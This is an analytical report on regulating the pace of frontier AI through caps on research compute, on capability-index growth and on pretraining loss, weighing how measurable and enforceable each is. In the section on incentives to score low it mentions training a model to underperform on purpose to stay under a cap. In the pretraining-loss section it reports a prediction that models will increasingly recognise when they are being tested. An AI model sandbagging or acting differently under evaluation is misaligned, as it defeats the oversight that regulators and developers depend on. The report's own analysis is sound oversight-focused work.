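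The arithmetic so far covers only the search for better methods. The compute for the next model's training run comes out of the same 15%, so if the company divides its research compute as before, that run also has 4.3 times fewer operations. Capability should therefore grow at less than half its former rate at first.

This effect fades because the cap limits research to a fixed share of compute, and companies keep adding chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold. At that rate, 15% of the company's total compute matches its old research compute after about 17 months (log 4.3 / log 2.8 = 1.4 years). From the first day of the cap, the company has as much research compute as it would have had about 17 months earlier without the cap, and it knows at least as much as it would have known then. If compute has grown steadily and continues to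 do so, and the company would otherwise have kept research at 64%, the cap can't delay any milestone by more than about 17 months, whatever the exponent.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the idea that growth in compute matters most in the long run. In the paper, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. A cap set at a constant share lowers research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. To hold research compute at the lower level, a regulator would have to cut the cap from 15% to about 5% after one year and to about 2% after two.

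Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which is within the 17-month limit. They assume that the cap starts in January 2027 and that companies obey it. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work is July 2027. If that is the milestone, six months of progress remain when the cap begins. At half speed, that progress would take twelve months, a delay of six months. For a full year's delay, progress would have to run at a third of its normal speed. Smaller training runs could explain the extra delay, as could the later arrival of AI systems good enough to speed up the research.

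The delay could come closer to the 17-month limit under ronbodkin's own baseline forecast, in which AI improves only slowly at judging research whose value is hard to measure. The same milestone then comes in February 2029, which gives a cap two years to slow progress. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. The cap does take effect at once, though, and elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate it about as highly as a deployment lag or slightly higher.

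A cap would not slow a company outside it. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If both now use 64% of their compute for capabilities research, the American company could cut its share to about 18% and still match its rival. At 15% it would fall slightly behind, unless China adopted the same cap. Parrack nonetheless thinks the United States has room for pacing, partly because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could set its research budget at, say, twice China's.

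### What counts as capabilities work?

Everything above assumes that someone can tell which jobs belong in the 64%. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition under which a tight cap slows AI progress even when companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid it. They also want reasonable experts to agree on most cases. Simply counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these goals. Westover and Sheffield reject that definition because they think companies should be able to spend the rest of their computing on safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

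Westover and Sheffield exempt some kinds of work from the cap, but they would rather count too much than exempt too much. Wrongly counting a harmless project takes up a little of the company's room under the cap, while wrongly exempting one that advances capabilities lets the company use unlimited compute on it. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping those for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

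They also treat jobs that need little computing as negligible. This makes sense when measuring a share, since a job that uses a thousandth of the company's chips hardly changes the share, whichever category the auditor puts it in. But such a job could still have a large effect on capability. A good idea can take almost no computing to think of and little to test, and a cap on computing limits it only when the company tries it at scale.

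Safety research is the most awkward case, because much of it also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions better, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities toward the limit, even if it also improves safety. This prevents companies from avoiding the limit by labeling capabilities work as safety research. But it also means that such safety work must compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15%, and a company under commercial pressure may well cut the safety work first.

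The AI Futures Project's August proposals avoid having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research by requiring openness. A company would spend at least 70% of its computing on customers and 25% on safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. It could still use the safety share for capabilities research, but it would pay for all of that work and its competitors would share the benefit. However, a company may keep its best code and methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

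Even then, safety work would add some capability. When the Project models these minimums, it leaves 5% of computing for capabilities research and assumes that the safety work adds as much capability as another 5% would. This doubles the effective research compute, which by the square-root rule makes progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would be with the official 5% alone.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well the safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

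Gan's results also cast doubt on cutting capability research at all. When full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking the extra computing for safety research from customers, and using most of it early, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one percentage point more. Taking computing only from customers isn't pacing, because it leaves the date of every capability unchanged. The result holds for Gan's baseline limit on how much service customers may lose, and it depends on safety research turning computing into safety about as well as Gan assumes. If safety research mostly needs time, delaying capabilities is worth more.

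Customer data is another borderline case. Answering a customer's question is outside the cap, but if the company later trains on the conversation, it has generated training data with computing that it recorded as customer service. Larsen and Dean's log marks such exchanges so that the company can add them to the capabilities total. The AI Futures Project's August version is stricter and would have companies agree not to train on customer data at all. Counting the exchanges is less restrictive, but it includes only the computing used to produce them, and a conversation in which an expert corrects the model's mistakes may be far more valuable as training data than that amount suggests.

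### How accurately could an auditor check the share?

Larsen and Dean think their basic method is good enough for voluntary disclosure but not for a binding slowdown, because a cap gives companies strong reasons to undercount. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, unsupported by any record of past audits. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

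A company could undercount its capabilities research by describing it as safety or product work, having an outside firm do it, or leaving machines out of the log. A team that knows its project will lose computing if it counts as capabilities research has a strong reason to see the project as something else, and thousands of such small decisions can shift the total without anyone deliberately lying or giving an order. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to state explicitly that they are not misclassifying work or moving it to outside firms.

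The effect of a 6% error depends on whether it is 6% of the reported research compute or 6% of all the company's computing. In the first case, a company that reports using 15% of its computing for research may really be using 15.9%, which changes almost nothing. In the second, the true share could be 21%. Research compute would then have fallen by a factor of 3.0 instead of 4.3, and progress would run at 57% of its old rate instead of 48%, so most of the slowdown would remain. Under the August proposal, which leaves only 5% for capabilities research, the same six-point error would mean that a company could be using 11%, more than double what the rule allows.

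## Can the growth of benchmark scores be capped?

A company can stay within its share of computing and still discover a method that makes its next model far better. A cap on benchmark scores would cover that improvement, because it applies to what the finished model can do. But such a cap needs a score whose growth means the same thing from one year to the next, and single benchmarks don't provide one.

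### Why points on a benchmark are a poor unit

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models get nearly every question right and scores stop rising. A model that scores 98% can gain at most two more points, so a cap of ten points a year would not limit how much it improves. Even those two points may be out of reach, because several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, as Krajewski and colleagues note.

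Companies P and Q illustrated a mismatch between points and ability. Below saturation, this mismatch is largest for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step fails, again with independent errors. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.9⁵⁰ of such tasks, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step it completes about 8%, and at 99% about 61%.

Suppose a company halves its model's error rate per step every year, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%. The share of tasks the model completes rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and then 53%, a gain of 7 points in the first year, 21 in the second and 25 in the third. A cap of ten points a year would allow only the first of these improvements, even though the error rate halved each time.

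The same arithmetic lies behind a long dispute over "emergent" abilities. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that on some tasks small models do no better than chance while larger ones suddenly do well. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests and from tests with too few questions. On a test of 100 fifty-step tasks, a model with a 0.5% chance of completing each task will most likely complete none, so its score won't show the progress it has made. If the researchers gave credit for each correct step, they would see steady improvement.

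Later work draws on both positions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some scores become predictable only after the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Krajewski and colleagues likewise accept that some jumps are artefacts of scoring and that others may be real breaks. For a cap, the scoring explanation is only partly reassuring. Someone worried about completed cyberattacks cares whether all 50 steps succeed, so the jump is real to them even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

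### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by combining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

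expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

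A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. The program doesn't use a model's training compute or release date. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end of the scale carry little information.

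Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its November newsletter it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress.

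In theory the scale is linear, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a rise from 100 to 110 as just as impressive as one from 140 to 150. By the formula, a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 8 on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and by about 2.2 on one with WeirdML's, wherever on the scale the model starts. The scale therefore defines an equal step consistently, which raw scores do not.

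Equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount more of the thing being measured. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but the same gain in score may reflect a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others. This objection matters little for a level cap. It is hard to answer for a rate cap, except by saying that legislators may choose a convention and accept its imprecision.

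They would also have to choose a version of the index. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November the figure was 169. Three points would be about five months of allowed growth under a cap of seven points a year.

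A regulator could avoid such shifts by freezing the benchmarks and their difficulties in law, but then scores would saturate again. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model 15 points above the difficulty level scores about 96%. If its ability grows by 7 points over the next year, it will score 99.0%, and if it grows by 14, it will score 99.8%, a difference that a few wrongly labelled questions would hide.

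### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve with the same S-shape as Epoch AI's. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability, so each doubling of the horizon counts as the same increase in ability.

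A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A law that allowed two doublings of the time horizon a year would have been strict for models in the first range,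 where a small improvement brings several doublings, and lax for models in the second.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. This fits Epoch AI's index, the ECI, reasonably well. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so growth of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

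Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than other experts, by as much as individual experts differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then really be 17 or 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

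Such errors matter more for a level cap than for a rate cap. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress, so a ceiling of 40 hours could take effect four months early or late. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler says METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the rate as well, and asks METR for the data to test this.

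### How long it takes to notice a change of rate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the index to detect sudden accelerations, such as those AI might cause by automating research. A regulator enforcing a rate cap would also have to detect accelerations, and would have to prove them to a company that disputes the result.

How long a regulator needs to detect a breach of the cap depends on the error in each score. Epoch AI publishes a separate 90% credible interval for each model, but for simplicity, assume that every score has a standard error of 2 points, which would make the interval about 3.3 points on either side. Suppose that the law allows a rise of 7 points a year and a company's scores rise by 14. If the regulator compares two of the company's models, both scores contain error, so the standard error of the difference is 2 × √2, or 2.8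 points. To rule out chance at the usual 95% level, the measured rise has to exceed the legal one by 1.96 × 2.8, or 5.5 points. The company's excess grows by 7 points a year, so it takes 5.5/7 of a year, or between nine and ten months, to reach 5.5 points.

Even then the regulator has only an even chance of proving its case, since the measured rise is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For a four-in-five chance, the models must be about 14 months apart. The wait is far longer if the company exceeds the limit by less:

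| Legal limit, points a year | Actual growth, points a year | Wait for an even chance of proof | Wait for a four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 9.5 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 14 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 12 | 14 | 33 months | 48 months |
| 15 | 29 | 5 months | 7 months |

Testing more models shortens the wait only slightly. Adding three models evenly spaced between the original two cuts the wait in the top row from 9.5 months to about 8.5, because models near the middle of the period add little information about the slope. But assuming independent errors may be too pessimistic. If a benchmark overstates the capability of both of a company's models by the same amount, that error cancels when the regulator subtracts one score from the other.

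A rate cap on an index could therefore only be coarse. A regulator could enforce, with about a year's delay, a rule that halved the recent trend, but could hardly enforce one that trimmed it from 14 points to 12. During the nine or ten months in the top row, the company gains 5.5 points more than the law allows, equal to nearly ten months of permitted growth. The regulator could then halt the company until the limit rises to its score.

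A schedule of rising ceilings would shorten the wait to prove a violation, because the law would set the starting point and the regulator would need to measure only one new score. If the ceiling starts at the company's current ability and rises by 7 points a year, the regulator would have an even chance of proving that a company growing by 14 points a year is over the limit after just under seven months.

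One real example is Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the method summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few benchmarks link it to Epoch AI's public data, so points on the two indexes are not equivalent. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its scores over time and compares their slopes. METR used the AECI to study progress at Anthropic and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the speedup for capabilities more broadly as about twofold, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3.

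An interval that wide would cause problems in court. If the law had allowed progress to speed up by at most 50%, Anthropic would be well over the limit by METR's central estimate but under it at the bottom of the interval.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. METR's chart shows a recent trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart and proposes that it shows a large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but dprkay thinks a jump with a moderately steeper slope fits quite well. The difference matters legally because the company would be breaking a rate cap continuously on METR's reading, while on dprkay's most of the excess came from one step that the company may not repeat soon.

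In its work on whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI considers seven possible shapes for the trend, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and an exponential. A rate cap would have to specify in advance which shape the regulator will fit, or each side will choose the one that suits it.

### Capabilities that are getting harder to measure

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, and introduces METR's own capability index, the MCI. Part of the problem is the length of the tasks. In May 2026 METR had warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. To time people on a week-long task, METR needs several people to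 spend a week each attempting it. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, but the human times are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

New tasks also change what the horizon measures. METR (2026) acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" when it enlarged its task collection in January, but judged the improvement worth it. That is reasonable for research, but a company close to a legal limit would object.

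The deeper problem is that an index of benchmark scores may not track skill at work a computer can't check. Reinforcement learning has driven rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can tell whether an answer is right, as it can for METR's older tasks. The update includes tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index made mostly of checkable tasks may therefore rise quickly while models improve slowly or not at all at choosing good research directions, a skill that matters a great deal for building the next model.

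Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index, the ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons that people had projected from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's.

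Naam's comparison uses an index for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and real projects include some tasks that no one could complete. A constant gap would also not undermine a rate cap, because a horizon that is always 33 times too long still doubles on the right dates. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If so, a cap on the index would restrain growth that companies are not yet seeing in their own work. Conversely, once models learn judgement, research could speed up with little warning from an index that mostly measures coding.

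### The incentive to score low

Today developers want high scores, and evaluators have learned to look for inflated ones. One cause is contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, so the model has in effect seen the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect contamination in INCITE, the one model family of the five they studied that did not follow the pattern of the others. Developers can also publish only their best results, or train a model specifically for the tests that customers look at. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but accepts that it will overestimate models trained for particular benchmarks.

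A cap would reverse these incentives. A company near the limit would want its model to look weak, and most existing safeguards are designed to catch inflated scores. The company would have a reason to remove leaked questions from its training data, which is welcome, but also to publish its worst results. Noise alone would let it understate its score. If it could test a model five times with a standard error of 2 points and report the lowest result, the reported score would be 2.3 points too low on average. Under a limit of 7 points a year, that would allow about four months of extra growth.

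Much of a model's score depends on how hard the tester works to get its best performance. METR adjusts the tools each model uses by trying them on practice tasks, and afterwards checks that the model had a large enough token budget. A company that wanted a low score could skip both steps, and could also train the model to underperform on purpose.

A company could honestly meet an index cap by specialising. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Even general models score differently across fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A company that cared mainly about automating its own research could let a model's other skills lag, keep the overall index under the limit, and advance as fast as it liked in the field that worries people most. Separate limits for each field would prevent this,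 but each would rest on fewer benchmarks and so have larger errors.

The company could also keep its best model to itself. Epoch AI and METR mostly test public models, and METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. The AECI covers unreleased models, but Anthropic runs most of the tests itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Some test questions should stay secret so that they can't leak into training data, but under a cap the regulator would have to own the secret tests.

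### Forecasting a score before training

Developers already train small models to predict how large ones will perform, so a regulator could require a forecast and refuse permission for any training run predicted to exceed the limit. Defenders of a score cap use this argument to answer the objection that a score comes too late because the model must exist before it can be tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues used multiple-choice tests to examine why such forecasts often fail. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a question, and the probability of the correct answer rises quite steadily with training compute. The test score, however, depends only on whether the correct answer gets a higher probability than the few wrong answers listed. For example, a small model might give the right answer 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that is not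 among the choices. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%, and so get the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability.

The researchers measured how much this weakens the correlation with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer only with the choices offered, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. To forecast a score, a developer therefore also has to predict how the model's wrong answers will change, which has been studied much less.

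Krajewski and colleagues had more success because they predicted the score on a whole benchmark, where fluctuations on single questions partly cancel out. Their error averaged two percentage points but varied widely. It was about half a point on SciQ, another set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than first predicting the loss and converting it into accuracy, because the second method adds up the errors of both steps.

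If forecasts for frontier models were this good, they would be precise enough for a cap. For a model that scores around 50%, an error of two percentage points corresponds to about 0.4 index points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and one index point on one with WeirdML's. Both are smaller than the standard error of 2 points assumed above for a finished model.

The conditions favoured accurate forecasts, though. All the models came from the same recipe, and the forecasts covered only pretraining, not whatever a company adds afterwards. The largest run had 6.7 times the compute of the runs used to predict it. A developer that wanted the same accuracy would have to use about 15% of the final run's compute on a trial run, and that trial model might itself be quite capable. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's average results on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth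 of its compute, but some individual problems did not follow the trend.

Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing, because those results were too noisy. A regulator could therefore forecast how much a model will improve at tasks that small models can already do a little. But the regulator would have no trend to extend for an ability that none of the small models show, which is the case that most worries people who want a cap.

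## Would a limit on pretraining loss hold capability down?

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, and they can forecast it from small training runs, whereas benchmark scores can jump without much warning. Loss also falls when a developer finds a better method or better training text, so a limit on loss would cover gains that a ceiling on training compute misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested such a limit on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both published loss figures for their own company's models, which AI companies rarely do.

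### Loss, perplexity and compression

Pretraining loss, L, is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. If a model always splits its probability equally among k tokens, one of them correct, its perplexity is k, so perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. OpenAI's losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 correspond to perplexities of about 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order. People in this debate often say "perplexity" when they are quoting the loss.

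Loss also measures compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store likely tokens with short codes and unlikely ones with long codes, averaging L / ln 2 bits per token at a loss of L. A million tokens of program code would take about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and 137 kilobytes at 0.76. Some of the saving comes from easy predictions, such as a closing bracket. But predicting the next line of a program often requires knowing what the program is for, so a better compressor may well be a more capable model. Pachocki calls progress in compression the main way that surprising new capabilities emerge, and describes most other AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this progress produces.

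OpenAI's figures are far below the loss of 1.97 calculated earlier for Chinchilla, but the two are not comparable because they were measured on different texts. Part of the gap arises because program code is more predictable than ordinary text.

### A limit that waits for better monitoring

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As the loss fell, models first became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open mathematical problems, starting at a loss of about 0.76.

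In a passage reprinted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also predicts that by then the main ways of auditing models will work less well, and that models will more often recognise when someone is testing them.

Developers would therefore agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki wants that condition to be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A second limit would follow, with its own milestone. In Carlsmith's terms, this is green-lighting. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit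 would be set or when it would take effect.

Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses of using pretraining loss as the limit, all of which Pachocki concedes: companies' losses are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to tests whose results anyone could act on, it doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Pretraining loss is detached from practical tests because it is an average over all tokens. A fall of 0.05 could mean that a model predicts every token slightly better, or that its probability for one token in fifty, perhaps the decisive tokens in difficult programs, rose from 1% to 12% while the rest stayed the same. These two models might have different skills. The AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure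 of Intelligence* (2026).

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, which is the constant E in the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Nobody knows E for OpenAI's code, so it is hard to say how much a given fall in loss matters. If E is 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59% of the avoidable loss, but if E is 0.3, it removed only 33%. This uncertainty would be a problem for a rate cap on loss. It would affect a level cap less, because a level cap only requires that loss rank models correctly, although whoever sets the level still has to guess what models will be able to do at that loss.

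### Why did loss begin to fall faster?

Two days after OpenAI published its data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, leaving out an internal model also shown on the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

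Suppose OpenAI's best model is at 0.76 and developers agree to stop at 0.70. They would reach the limit in less than five months at the recent rate, but at the earlier rate it would take nearly three years, during which the limit would have no effect.

The exact ratio is unreliable. METR gives a range of four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The range is wide because the earlier rate is close to zero. If that rate were 0.030 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would drop from about 7 to about 5, with no change in how fast the loss is falling today.

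One explanation is that AI now speeds up the research behind pretraining, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that a more ordinary one should be the default. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, then solved the problem and applied them all at once in larger and larger training runs. The timing fits this account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months later, which is long enough for another very large run, since outsiders think one takes three or four months.

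If gw is right, the recent rate will not last, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.06 a year. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in roughly a year. Anthropic's figures give this view some support. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

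The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. The test consists of code, and recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The best evidence against Ord's explanation is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable parameters on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measurements correlated strongly, which makes a distortion specific to code less likely, though none of the 19 models belongs to the series on OpenAI's chart.

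A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also have distorted the chart. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one contains more text. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average, a model just as good as its predecessor would have a loss of about 0.93 instead of 0.90, which would hide more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected switch would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the ratio. The switch can't have caused the break itself, which came almost two years later.

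Capability indices show no break matching the one in pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when growth became 90% faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat then. OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a new change in trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025.

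METR offered a possible explanation in a 5 December research note, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so progress in using them raises the scores even when the loss hardly changes. According to the note, the balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. But for the index to keep rising steadily through 2026, gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow just as pretraining picked up, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence.

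Whatever caused the break, the years before it are evidence against relying on a limit on loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress.

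### Kaplan's comparison of four models

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The first objection to using it as a limit is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the shared loss of GPT-4o and o1 as about 0.904. Suppose a rule forbade any model with a loss below 0.88:

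| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Under a limit at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The rule would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while pretraining loss falls by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

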